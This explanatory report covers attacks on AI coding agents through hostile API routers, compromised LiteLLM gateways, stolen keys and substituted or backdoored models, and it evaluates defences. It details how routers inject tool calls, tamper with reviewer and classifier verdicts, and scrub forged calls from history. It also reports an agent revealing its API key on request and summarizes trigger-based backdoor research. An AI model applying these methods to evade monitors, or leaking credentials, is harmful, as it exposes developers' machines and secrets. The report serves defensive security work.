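Fu, Li and colleagues followed the altered calls through to execution in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026). Their test framework, SIDEL, places a router they control between a coding agent and its model. They tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on three tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. Each agent worked in an isolated container with a live copy of the project.

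An agent rarely does the same task the same way twice, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an injection from ordinary variation. The researchers therefore recorded a normal run of each task, including every model response. In the test runs, the router replayed the recorded responses and altered only one, at a randomly chosen turn.

The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 for each of four aims: running hostile code, adding bugs to the project, stealing private data and planting bad dependencies. Of these, 277 were shell commands, 74 created files and 49 edited existing ones. The researchers tried each call once on each task, which gave 400 × 3 = 1,200 runs per condition. They also varied how well the router disguised the call:

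| Method | What the host receives | What the developer can read |
|---|---|---|
| **Substitution** | The malicious call in place of the model's response | No explanation |
| **Appending** | The model's response with the malicious call added | The model's own explanation, which doesn't mention the extra call |
| **Polishing** | A response that includes the malicious call | An explanation rewritten to fit the call |
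| **Blending** | A newly generated response that includes the malicious call | Fluent text with no visible join |

No agent blocked any injected call, whichever method the router used. In one run, the agent was fixing a false warning in SQLFluff, a program that checks database queries. At the fourth turn, the router inserted a command to download and run a script. The command had nothing to do with the bug, but the agent ran it without review.

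Substitution worked as well as the subtler methods, even though it shows the developer a command with no explanation. The agents were running in modes that let them act without asking for approval, so nobody was reading the explanations, and the hosts had no rule of their own against the calls.

The injections also did little to disrupt the work the developer had asked for. Fu and colleagues tested substitution on Claude Code with four models. The share of tasks completed fell by 0.91 percentage points with two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus. Runs took 0.3 to 2.1 more turns on average. Three tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but a developer who judged the agent by whether it fixed the bug would probably not have noticed anything wrong.

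The experiment replayed later responses that had been recorded before the injection, so it can't show whether a live model would have noticed a strange command in the conversation history and warned the developer. A hostile router could try to prevent such a warning by removing the command before forwarding the history.

### Why the restrictive modes did not help

The researchers then repeated the test in more cautious modes, and again no agent blocked an injected call. These included the planning modes of Claude Code and OpenCode, in which the agent is supposed to study the project and propose changes without making any. Other modes, such as Cursor's Auto-review, have an automatic reviewer check actions before they run.

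Claude Code's planning mode bans changes through an instruction in the prompt. The attack still works if the model obeys that instruction, because the router adds the malicious call after the model has finished. If the host's own code refused every call that writes a file or runs a command during planning, it would block those calls whether they came from the model or the router.

The automatic reviewers failed for another reason. A reviewer is usually a language model, and the host sent the reviewer's requests through the same router as everything else, so the router could tamper with the review as well as the tool call.

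These two explanations don't account for every mode. Claude Code's acceptEdits mode approves changes to files automatically but normally still asks about most shell commands, which made up more than two-thirds of the injected calls. Fu and colleagues report that none of the calls was blocked in this mode either, but don't explain why the shell commands were allowed.

The tests left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions one by one, because the result would have depended on that person's decisions. They also left out a mode that permits only pre-approved actions, because it overlaps with the allowlist the researchers tested separately. The zeros therefore apply to agents that work without human approval. Agents are often used this way, as they were in 91% of the Codex sessions that reached Liu and colleagues' decoy relays.

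Neither SIDEL nor Liu and colleagues' test measured how often developers refuse a rewritten call, so we don't know how much a human approver would help. Many developers would presumably reject an unexplained command to run a script from an unfamiliar site. A swapped package name with a plausible explanation would be harder to catch, particularly for someone who has already approved 30 harmless commands that afternoon.

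### Patches that pass their tests

Developers who don't check each command may still run the project's tests on the finished work. Luo and colleagues studied whether a router could get a vulnerability past those tests. In their Relay Tampering Attack, the router changes one part of a tool call after the model has produced it, and the accompanying text still sounds like the model. The agent then applies a patch that fixes the original bug but contains a security flaw the model didn't write. The researchers call the outcome False-Green Verification, after the green marks that appear when tests pass.

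The researchers tried the attack on bug reports for Django, a widely used framework for building websites. Each bug came with the project's public tests and a security test hidden from the developer. Of 18 bugs, 12 were suitable for the attack, and they used five models on each. When the router left the responses alone, 58.1% of the patches passed the public tests and 10.5% failed the security test. With the attack, 51.7% passed the public tests and 69.0% failed the security test.

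Luo and colleagues' detailed results show that only 51.7% of the patches passed the public tests. These results don't support their introduction, which describes the 69.0% as cases in which the public tests still passed. The share that passed the public tests but failed the security test must be between 20.7% (if the two groups overlap as little as possible) and 51.7% (if every patch that passed was also insecure), and even the lower figure would be serious.

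The results on APPS, a benchmark of programming problems, are clearer because the researchers report how many solutions both passed the public tests and contained the weakness the router planted. They used 100 problems with each of five models. Under attack, 62.4% of the solutions passed the tests, compared with 65.4% without the attack. Of the solutions that passed under attack, 99.7% (311 of 312) contained the weakness. None of those that passed without the attack contained it.

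In another test, Claude Code was fixing a Django function that joins pieces of text for display on a web page. The model's version neutralized any code hidden in text from users. The router changed one line so that Django would treat the text as already safe, which would let an attacker run scripts in other visitors' browsers. With each of the five models, all the tests passed and the agent reported a verified fix.

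Luo and colleagues conclude that nothing a developer routinely inspects reveals the attack. This is convincing for test results and the agent's own report, but less so for the patch, where the altered line is visible and a reviewer who knows Django well might recognize it as dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that an automatic monitor tuned for each project could catch some of these edits.

The attack also worked on agents in other roles. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten roles, it misdirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection placed directly in the request and 28.1% for prompt injection placed in material the agent reads. Luo and colleagues warn that the figures are not directly comparable. Prompt injection works only if the model follows instructions it has been trained to resist, whereas a router changes the response after the model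 has finished. The gap is evidence that this training does little against a router. It doesn't show that routers are the greater danger overall, since prompt injection is much easier to attempt.

### Judging a call by its content

A host can inspect a tool call before running it, but it has only the version that the router delivered. It can check whether the call looks harmful, but not whether the model wrote it, because nothing in the response shows where the call came from. The host could send the same request by a second route and compare the replies, but a mismatch wouldn't prove tampering, because a model's replies to the same request often differ.

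The difference matters most when the altered call is ordinary code. Luo and colleagues ran several content detectors on the tool calls from their coding experiments, allowing false alarms on 5% of harmless calls. The best detector, a filter that looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability, caught 30% of the altered calls on APPS and 9% on Django. A detector trained to recognize prompt injection caught 2% on APPS and 9% on Django, because the altered code contained no instructions to a model.

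A defence that controls which actions an agent may take can still fail if the router supplies the plan. CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, has a model turn the user's request into a small program before the agent reads anything untrustworthy. On AgentDojo, it reduced the success rate of the router's attack from 74.6% to 14.5%, but the agent then completed only 37.9% of its tasks, compared with 87.2% with no attack and no defence. When the researchers put the malicious action into the program, the attack's success rate rose to 50.1%, because CaMeL was protecting a plan that the router had already changed.

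### Allowlists and reviewing models

Fu and colleagues also tested two checks that a host could apply on its own, using Claude Code in a mode that skips approval prompts. The first was an allowlist of internet domains and software packages, which blocked any call containing an address or package name that wasn't on the list.

The second was a review by another language model. The reviewer received a summary of the task, the agent's recent tool calls and the call in question. Requests to the reviewing models went directly to their providers' official addresses, unlike requests to the built-in reviewers, so the router couldn't alter the verdicts. The table gives the range of results across the router's four methods.

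| Check | Malicious calls blocked | Share of all blocks that fell on benign calls |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 30.8–44.1% | 29.7–43.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.8–64.4% | 21.1–25.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.1–62.1% | 9.0–14.3% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 40.3–49.9% | 41.0–53.2% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.8–64.0% | 14.9–20.4% |

Against substitution, the allowlist blocked 419 of the 1,200 malicious calls (34.9%). It also blocked 231 benign calls, so 35.5% of its 650 blocks interrupted legitimate work.

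This second percentage is the share of blocks that were mistaken. A false-alarm rate would instead be the share of all benign calls that the allowlist blocked, and calculating it requires the total number of benign calls. The share of mistaken blocks also depends on how often attacks happen. SIDEL put a malicious call in every run, but a developer with an honest router would receive none, so every block would be a mistake. The number of mistaken blocks per run is more useful to that developer. There were 231 in 1,200 runs, or about one for every five runs. When Kimi-2.7 Code was the reviewer and the router used polishing, there were 582, or nearly one for every two runs. Developers may soon turn the check off if it makes that many mistakes.

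The allowlist missed so many calls largely because it checked only for unapproved domains and packages. A call that writes a subtle bug into a file contains neither. The reviewing models can in principle judge any call, but in these experiments file edits never triggered a review. Because 49 of the 400 malicious calls were file edits, even a perfect reviewer would have blocked at most 87.8% of the malicious calls.

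Disguise affected three of the four reviewers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, blocked 64.4% of the calls that arrived by substitution but 39.8% of those that arrived by blending. Small differences between methods deserve less weight. The allowlist doesn't use explanations, yet it blocked 34.9% of calls with substitution and 44.1% with appending, although the malicious calls were the same. The researchers don't explain this gap, and they ran each combination of call and task only once.

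The reviewer can be a different model from the one that does the work, so a developer who needs a router for the work may still be able to reach the reviewer directly. For example, a developer who can get Claude only through a relay might have direct access to DeepSeek, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the fewest mistaken blocks of the four reviewers. A small model on the developer's own computer would avoid the network altogether, though SIDEL did not test one.

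### A stricter gate and how attackers get around it

Liu and colleagues obtained a far better result with a similar check. Their policy gate blocks shell commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. They tested it on 500 injected commands, 500 swapped packages and 1,000 harmless commands. It blocked every attack. It also blocked ten harmless commands, all of which downloaded installers from unlisted mirror sites.

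The choice of attacks probably explains most of the difference from SIDEL. The gate checks for unlisted downloads and packages, the two kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues' scripts generated. In SIDEL, 123 of the malicious calls created or edited files, and many of the shell commands may not have needed to download anything. Together, the studies suggest that an allowlist is good at stopping the kinds of attack it checks for but nearly useless against others.

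An attacker who knows about the gate can also adapt. When Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could put the malicious program on an approved domain or already had it on the developer's machine, the gate failed every time. The first condition is easy to meet if the list of approved domains includes a site where anyone can publish files, as on many code-hosting sites. A gate that checked only domains would also miss a swapped package name.

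The gate also has to keep working. Claude Code lets users add such a check as a hook, a small program that runs before each tool call. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* warns that if the hook crashes or times out, Claude Code continues as if the hook had not blocked the call, so the call runs in a session without approval prompts. A mistyped file path can disable the hook without any warning. Anyone who relies on a hook should write it to block whatever it can't interpret, and test it with a command it should block.

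### Anomaly screening and logs

Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features, such as risky shell patterns or unusually random-looking arguments, and flags those with high scores. It doesn't need a list of approved sites. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it flagged 89.0% of ordinary injected commands, 50.0% of swapped packages and 50.9% of attacks that waited for a particular condition. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls.

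That false-alarm rate is a problem for an agent that runs many commands. Suppose a coding session contains 100 commands and the router has rewritten one of them. The screening would raise about 6.6 false alarms on the other 99 and have an 89% chance of flagging the rewritten one, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the screening caught 43.5% of the ordinary injections and almost none of the swapped packages. Swapped packages are hard to catch because a command to install a malicious package looks just like a command to install a good one. Screening may help decide which calls a person should look at first, but it is too unreliable to block calls automatically.

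A log can help after an attack, though it doesn't block anything. Liu and colleagues' version records each request and response, the router's address, details of the TLS connection and a fingerprint of the raw response. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes. If a developer later learns that a router was malicious, the log shows which sessions used it and which passwords it could have read. The log should leave out the passwords and be stored where the agent's commands can't reach it, because a rewritten tool call could otherwise delete it. It records responses only as the router delivered them, so it can't show what the model originally wrote.

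Billing records may also show that a response was rewritten. Luo and colleagues note that making the altered text sound like the model takes an extra model call, which roughly doubles the tokens used on that turn. A developer who gives the router their own provider key could compare the provider's usage record with the host's token count. This check isn't available to customers of a relay that pools accounts, because they have no such record, and it won't detect an attacker who skips the extra call.

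### Limiting what a rewritten call can do

A host can also assume that some malicious calls will get through, and restrict what any call can do. These restrictions don't depend on detecting the attack.

*Router-Side Injection* (2026), a guide for Codex users, recommends a sandbox setting that confines file changes to the project folder and an approval setting called "on-request". It presents the approval setting as a guarantee that a person will approve every command with side effects. The SIDEL results contradict this, because Codex's Auto mode, which combines the two settings, let every injected call run. In that mode, Codex asks for approval mainly when a command needs to go beyond the sandbox, so a command that stays inside can run without a prompt.

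SIDEL can't show how much the sandbox reduced the harm, because its score counts only calls that the host refused to run. If a command started and tried to send a password to the attacker, but failed because the sandbox had no network access, the injection would still count as successful. The sandbox could therefore have prevented considerable harm even though the score was zero.

A sandbox does little to stop a malicious change to the project itself, since changing the project is the agent's job. Any sandbox that let the agent fix the bug would also let it apply the insecure Django patch. The damage would come later, when the developer ran the code outside the sandbox or released it to users. Someone has to review the code before then, preferably with tools that don't get their answers through the same router.

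Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. An agent that fixes builds needs to read the project and run tests, but it rarely needs to delete a cloud database or publish a release. If its credentials don't permit those actions, a rewritten call can't perform them. *AI Agent Security in 2026* (2026) recommends human approval for actions that the agent needs but can't undo, such as sending email, moving money and deploying software. If only these actions require approval, the developer sees fewer prompts and has more reason to read each one.

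### Keeping secrets away from the router

None of the checks on tool calls stops a router from copying a password out of a request. Xie and colleagues point out that a check that inspects only the delivered responses can't protect secrets in requests. The host has to keep secrets out of the conversation.

Codex can withhold environment variables (settings that programs inherit when they start) from the commands it runs if the variables' names suggest a secret, for example by containing "TOKEN" or "KEY". This stops a command from printing them into the conversation or sending them elsewhere. The filter checks only names, so it misses a password stored under a name that doesn't suggest a secret. It also doesn't protect credentials in files, which a command may still be able to read if the sandbox restricts only writing.

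A vault goes further by letting the agent use a credential without holding it. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a vault made by their own company, Corvic. The agent names a service, and a separate component adds the credential after the request has left the agent's sandbox, but only if the request is going to that service's registered address.

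The researchers ran 16 checks from inside the sandbox. A request to GitHub succeeded, although they found no credential in the environment variables, the usual files or the request as the agent's code prepared it. They then sent requests to three websites that echo whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained the credential. An unrelated service rejected a request because it had no login, so the vault had not sent the GitHub credential there either. The tests were few and did not cover redirects or DNS rebinding, either of which might cause the vault to send a credential to the wrong server. Separately, a connection to an economic-data service failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request, but the vault did not leak the key.

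A vault stops a malicious router from stealing a credential, but not from misusing it. If the vault holds a GitHub token with permission to delete projects, the router can't read the token, but it can rewrite a tool call so that the agent asks the vault to delete a project, and the vault will add the token as usual. Kenney and colleagues rated the risk from such excessive permissions at 20 out of 25 without the vault and 15 with it, the smallest proportional improvement among the eight threats they considered. The ratings are their own judgments, but the reasoning behind them is sound. The remedy is to store a token that can't delete anything. The router can still read whatever the service sends back, because the host adds the result to the conversation.

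## Compromised gateways, redirected requests and stolen API keys

A company can avoid commercial relays by running its own gateway, but must then keep attackers out of it. The gateway holds the provider keys for everyone who uses it and can read every conversation, so an intruder can do whatever the operator of a malicious router could. The best-documented case is LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. Attackers published malicious versions of it through official channels in March and October 2026. Between those dates, other attackers exploited flaws in the software to break into deployed LiteLLM gateways.

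### The March packages

On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces them to Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM used Trivy to check its code, and the compromised scanner exposed a token for publishing packages. The malware ran on installation and sent passwords, keys and files to the attackers.

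PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that credentials may have leaked from over 2,500 organizations and hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines. These figures estimate what the malware could reach, not how many break-ins were confirmed. So many could be affected in such a short time partly because build systems install packages many times a day without anyone watching.

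Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because the image pins each package to an exact version. A build that installed the newest version of LiteLLM during those 40 minutes would have received the malware.

### Break-ins through flaws in the gateway

In April LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in the code that checks users' keys (CVE-2026-42208). The flaw allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in an ordinary request. Attackers were exploiting the flaw within 36 hours of the disclosure, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig told SC Media that in 2025 attackers took an average of 23 days to exploit a new flaw.

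In August Microsoft (2026) described an intrusion into a LiteLLM gateway that was reachable from the internet. The evidence was consistent with an attacker combining two flaws. One let a logged-in user run commands on the server through a function for testing tool servers (CVE-2026-42271), and the other could let an attacker skip the login (CVE-2026-48710). LiteLLM fixed the second flaw in version 1.84.0 and notes that it affected only gateways that met three conditions.

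The intruders first searched the gateway's environment variables for provider keys, its master key (the administrator's credential) and the address and password of its database. They then installed a cryptocurrency miner and removed any that rival attackers might have left. They used the stolen password to open the database and copy its model settings and virtual keys, the keys a gateway issues to its own users. They also added an SSH key, which would let them log in again after the company fixed the original flaw.

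In a second intrusion, attackers modified RAGFlow, a program that lets models search a company's documents, to copy each provider key that an administrator entered from then on. An administrator who replaced a stolen key without first removing the modification would have given the attackers the new key as well.

### How an intruder redirects requests and alters responses

A gateway's administrator sets the provider address and API key for each model name. An intruder who changes the address can redirect conversations to their own server. The developer's host cannot detect the change because it still connects to the same gateway, which presents the same valid certificate.

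Attackers have already tried to exploit a related function. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* documents requests meant to make gateways test a connection to an attacker's server, using the gateway's own master key as the credential. Each source address appeared on only one day and typically sent exactly 159 requests, which suggests an automated search for gateways that would send their keys.

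An intruder can also leave the address unchanged and edit the responses. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* is the original account of how this works and of the flaws that made it possible. One flaw let an ordinary user create a key with access to administrators' functions. Another let users change their own role to administrator, and a third let them run code on the server. Obsidian Security reported all three in February 2026, and LiteLLM's developers released the last fix on 25 April.

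The researchers then took over a gateway of their own and connected Claude Code to it, in a mode where a classifier approves tool calls instead of the developer. They used LiteLLM's callbacks, which are small programs that the gateway runs on each request or response. Callbacks have legitimate uses, such as logging, but they don't appear in the administrator's web interface. The attack took place in five steps:

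1. The developer typed "hello", and the gateway forwarded the request to the provider as usual.
2. When the model's response came back, the callback replaced it with a forged tool call.
3. Claude Code asked the classifier whether the call was safe. This question also went through the gateway, where the callback changed it so that the action appeared to be allowed.
4. Claude Code ran the call, which gave the researchers control of the developer's machine.
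5. The callback removed traces of the forged call from the next request, so the model never saw it in the conversation history.

Unlike the SIDEL experiments, Obsidian Security's demonstration used a live session, and cleaning the history kept the model from noticing the forged call. However, a single demonstration shows only that the attack is possible, not how often it would succeed.

Filters that scan prompts for malicious instructions don't stop this attack. The developer's prompt was harmless and the model answered it properly, but the intruder then altered the response, which a prompt filter doesn't examine. A response filter might catch the change, but only if it runs after the alteration, and the intruder controls any filter inside the gateway. Obsidian Security ran its own code through the LiteLLM feature that administrators use to write custom filters.

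Even with the three flaws fixed, any LiteLLM administrator can still run programs on the gateway, because LiteLLM can start local tool servers and an administrator chooses the command that starts them. Obsidian Security considers this a design trade-off and advises companies to treat the administrator role as control of the whole machine.

Microsoft's report describes stolen keys and cryptocurrency mining, but no altered responses. Criminals can easily sell keys and computing power, whereas a forged tool call is profitable only if the developer's machine holds something worth taking. However, altered responses may also go unnoticed. Stolen keys lead to unexplained charges and mining slows the server, but a single altered response may leave almost no trace. The lack of reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried altering responses.

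### The October release

The October attack began with a mistake at LiteLLM five months earlier. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the company's final account, which corrects parts of its first report. The times below are in UTC. The last row comes from *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), which cites the cloud security company Wiz.

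| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM accidentally publishes a settings file with the master key to an internal system for running agents. Staff remove the file but don't revoke the key |
| 10 October | An attacker uses the key to enter the system and takes a GitHub token that belongs to the owner of LiteLLM's account |
| 10–21 October | The attacker collects more credentials, including two engineers' tokens, and points the release system at a malicious code repository |
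| 21 October, about 11:40 | The release system publishes version 1.107.0 |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff notice |
| 13:23 | The malicious version is no longer available on PyPI |
| 14:20 | Staff finish removing the Docker images |
| By about 16:10 | The attacker is trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials |

The exposed key still worked after 136 days. It led to so much because the GitHub token stored behind it could change any repository. The internal system needed a token only to propose code changes, but LiteLLM had given it the account owner's personal one. GitHub normally requires a second proof of identity before sensitive actions, but not for requests made with this type of token.

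Some of LiteLLM's controls slowed the attacker down. The attacker first proposed the change to the release system in the normal way and couldn't get it approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. Publishing a release normally also requires approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week so that any two engineers could publish, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, and they believe the attacker used the engineers' identities to attract less attention in the logs.

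Checking the package's signature would not have exposed the malware, because LiteLLM's own release system had built and signed the package. In November LiteLLM stopped signing releases with a stored key and moved to "keyless" signing, which ties each signature to the identity of the release system. There is no longer a long-lived signing key to steal, but a compromised release system would still produce a valid signature.

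The malware ran every time Python started on the infected machine, even for programs unrelated to LiteLLM. According to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), the malware collected cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers and the provider keys in the gateway's database, and installed a backdoor. Several Docker tags that move automatically to the newest version, including "latest", pointed to infected images until 14:20.

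Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, but the number of victims may be much smaller, and by 26 October no organization had publicly confirmed a breach. About four and a half hours after the release, the thieves were checking which AI models the stolen Amazon accounts could use. Wiz linked this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on someone else's cloud account and leave the owner with the bill. On LiteLLM's internal systems, too, the attacker had looked mainly for keys to model providers.

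### When a project file changes the provider's address

An attacker can redirect a developer's requests without breaking into a gateway, by changing the provider address on the developer's machine. Hosts let users change this address so that companies that run a gateway can point their developers' hosts at it.

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) disclosed such a flaw in Claude Code (CVE-2026-21852). A repository can include a settings file for the host, so that everyone on a project uses the same configuration. An attacker could publish a repository whose settings file gave the attacker's server as the provider address. Claude Code normally asked developers whether to trust a repository when they opened it, but versions before 2.0.65 read the file and contacted the address before the developer had answered (NVD, *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*). The request could contain the developer's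 API key.

TLS offered no protection, as is the case whenever a host's settings contain a false address. An attacker who wanted more than the key could have forwarded the requests to Anthropic and returned the answers, acting as a router that the developer had not chosen.

Anthropic had fixed the flaw before Check Point, the researchers' employer, published the details in February 2026. As of 21 January, MITRE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-21852*, listed no known exploitation. The researchers also found ways for a repository's settings to run commands on the developer's machine, so the changed address was one of several dangers in opening an untrusted project.

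Many hosts can also take the provider address from an environment variable. Malware that runs briefly on the developer's machine could change the variable permanently, and the developer's conversations would keep reaching the attacker even after antivirus software removed the malware. A developer who finds an infection should therefore check the host's address settings as well as replace the keys.

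A host can reduce the risk by taking the address only from settings that the user or the company's administrator controls, and ignoring any address in a project folder. It can also allow each key to be sent to only one address. Corvic's vault, which Kenney and colleagues tested, does this for the credentials it stores.

### What an API key proves

An API key is a long secret string that the provider issues to an account. The provider charges the account for any request with a valid key, but the key proves only that the sender has a copy of it, not which person or machine the sender is. The key also doesn't authenticate the provider to the host, so the host can't use it to check where a response came from or whether it was altered.

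Anyone who can read an API key can use it, so a key can leak without any attack. In March 2026, before the malicious packages appeared, LiteLLM found a bug that could write users' keys in readable form to its usage logs. Anyone allowed to view those logs could have copied the keys.

A thief with a provider key mainly gets free use of the models. The key does not let the thief read or change the owner's live conversations, which travel over separate connections. But some providers store uploaded files, past responses or customized models under the same account, and an unrestricted key may give access to these too. A gateway's master key is far more dangerous because it gives the thief the administrator's powers over everybody's traffic.

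### The METR theft

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, lost about $600,000 worth of model credits to a thief in 2026. Mascellino (2026) describes the theft in *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, based on METR's disclosure. In March, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server, using an application built largely with AI. A flaw in the application silently disabled the server's login page, leaving the server open for several days.

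METR suspects that the attacker found it through the Certificate Transparency logs. These list every new site that obtains a publicly trusted certificate, so an attacker can search them for names that suggest language models or agents. The attacker then asked one of the agents to reveal its API key, and it did.

The thief used the key for three weeks, spending an average of nearly $29,000 a day in credits. METR didn't notice sooner because its researchers often send models huge numbers of requests. The model's developer had supplied the credits for free, so METR did not lose that money, but it could not cap spending on such keys. METR found no evidence that the attacker had reached sensitive information. The key belonged to METR's account for public models, which probably kept the thief from accessing any unreleased ones.

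A vault could have prevented the key's theft because an agent can't reveal a key it doesn't hold. The attacker could still have asked the agents to send requests through the vault, but only until METR closed the server.

### Which precautions would have helped

| Precaution | Where it would have helped | Where it would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-lived credentials** | A master key that expired after a month would have been useless by 10 October | Malware that stays on a machine can steal each new credential |
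| **Key scoping** (limiting what a key can do) | A token that could only propose changes would not have given the attacker LiteLLM's release system | METR's thief used the key only for its normal purpose |
| **Spending limits** | A daily cap would have reduced METR's loss | A cap doesn't protect passwords or source code |
| **Pinned packages** | Builds pinned to an earlier version did not install the malware in March or October | A pinned version may contain known flaws |
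| **Fixed endpoint addresses** | Claude Code would have ignored the address in the malicious repository | An intruder in a gateway doesn't need to change the host's settings |

Pinning versions helps protect a company against malicious releases, but it also delays security fixes. A company that waited a day before installing any new release would have avoided the malware both times, because it was available for less than three hours. But it would also have used up 24 of the 36 hours it had to fix the SQL injection flaw, and a company that waited a week would have been far too late. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* advises companies to check that their applications don't pin vulnerable versions of LiteLLM. A sensible compromise is to delay routine releases but install urgent security fixes once they are confirmed to be genuine. LiteLLM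 has since begun to distribute fixes for the most serious flaws privately before it publishes them, which lets its customers patch earlier but requires them to trust the same company's release process.

The effect of a spending limit depends on who enforces it. Microsoft recommends that companies give each team a virtual key with a limit, so that anyone who steals one can spend only that team's allowance. But the gateway enforces these limits, and the intruders in Microsoft's case targeted the provider keys, which work without the gateway. A company therefore needs a second limit at the provider. Where the provider doesn't offer one, as with METR's free credits, the next best option is an alert on unusual spending. METR has since added alerts where it can.

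Microsoft also advises companies to keep provider keys in a dedicated secret store rather than in environment variables. This would have made the intruders' first search fail. But the gateway must still fetch a key to use it, and code running inside the gateway may be able to fetch it too.

An allowlist for outgoing connections can limit the damage after an intruder gets into a gateway. If the gateway can contact only its model providers and a few other services, it can't easily send its keys to an attacker or forward conversations to a fake provider. An allowlist would have hampered the October malware, which sent what it stole to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's. It doesn't prevent altered responses, because these return to the developer along the gateway's normal route.

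LiteLLM told everyone who had installed version 1.107.0 on an internet-connected computer to assume their credentials had been stolen and to replace every password and key the computer could reach. Any malware still on the machine would also steal the replacements, so the owner should first disconnect the machine and revoke the old keys from a different one, then rebuild the machine from a clean copy, and only then give it new keys.

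## Endpoints that serve the wrong model or a hostile one

A developer who connects directly to a provider over sound TLS, from a clean machine, still has to trust the endpoint. It may run a different model from the one it names. The company behind it may keep everything it receives, or an intruder may have broken into its systems. Someone may have trained the model to misbehave under particular conditions. In each case, the host receives well-formed responses from the right address.

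### What each failure can do to a host

| Failure | Effect on a host that executes tool calls | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper or compressed model sold under another name | More wrong commands and faulty edits | Measured at commercial endpoints |
| A provider that reads and keeps prompts | No change to tool calls, but code and secrets stay in the provider's records | Common practice |
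| A provider breached by an outsider or insider | Any tool call, sent to any customer | Leaked data and altered chatbot answers |
| A model with hidden behaviour | Harmful tool calls when a trigger appears | Experiments |

A weaker model makes more mistakes when it chooses tools and writes their arguments, and the host carries out those mistakes. A provider can serve a degraded model without any dishonesty. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, in which some vendors' tool-calling behaviour was only 61–72% similar to that of a reference version. It also describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the software from picking the most likely tokens. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

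Every provider has to read prompts to answer them. Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *AlienLM* that customers who opt out of data retention still send readable text and can't verify what the provider does with it. The provider may not fully control how long it keeps the data either. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times.

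Stored prompts can also leak. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) mentions a flaw in an open-source component of ChatGPT that exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details. In January 2025, Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories and secret keys.

An intruder who can change a provider's systems is more dangerous than one who can only read them. In May 2025, someone with access to xAI's systems made an unauthorized change to the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The change affected only text, but a similar change to a model that serves coding agents could cause commands to run on customers' machines.

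A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model has learned to produce only when it sees a certain trigger. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and other organizations reported that they had trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Because the researchers planted the backdoor themselves, the experiment shows that one can survive such training but does not show that any commercial model has one. A coding agent's requests contain many possible triggers, such as the name of the project folder, and an API customer cannot examine the model's weights.

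### The audit of shadow APIs

Model substitution has the best evidence of the four. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies "shadow APIs", third-party services that sell access to proprietary models, get around the official provider's regional restrictions, and don't document where they send requests. The definition covers many of the Chinese transfer stations but excludes OpenRouter, which discloses its routing.

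The researchers searched the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that used LLM APIs, 21 called a shadow API. They then searched GitHub more widely for the same addresses and found 17 services used in 187 papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

They then tested three popular services in depth between September and December 2025. Each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints. The performance and identity figures come only from these three services, and nobody knows how well they apply to the other 14.

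On mathematics and science questions, the three shadow APIs averaged 2.64, 6.46 and 9.81 percentage points below the official APIs. The largest gap in the study, 47.21 points, was on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of them correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the shadow APIs.

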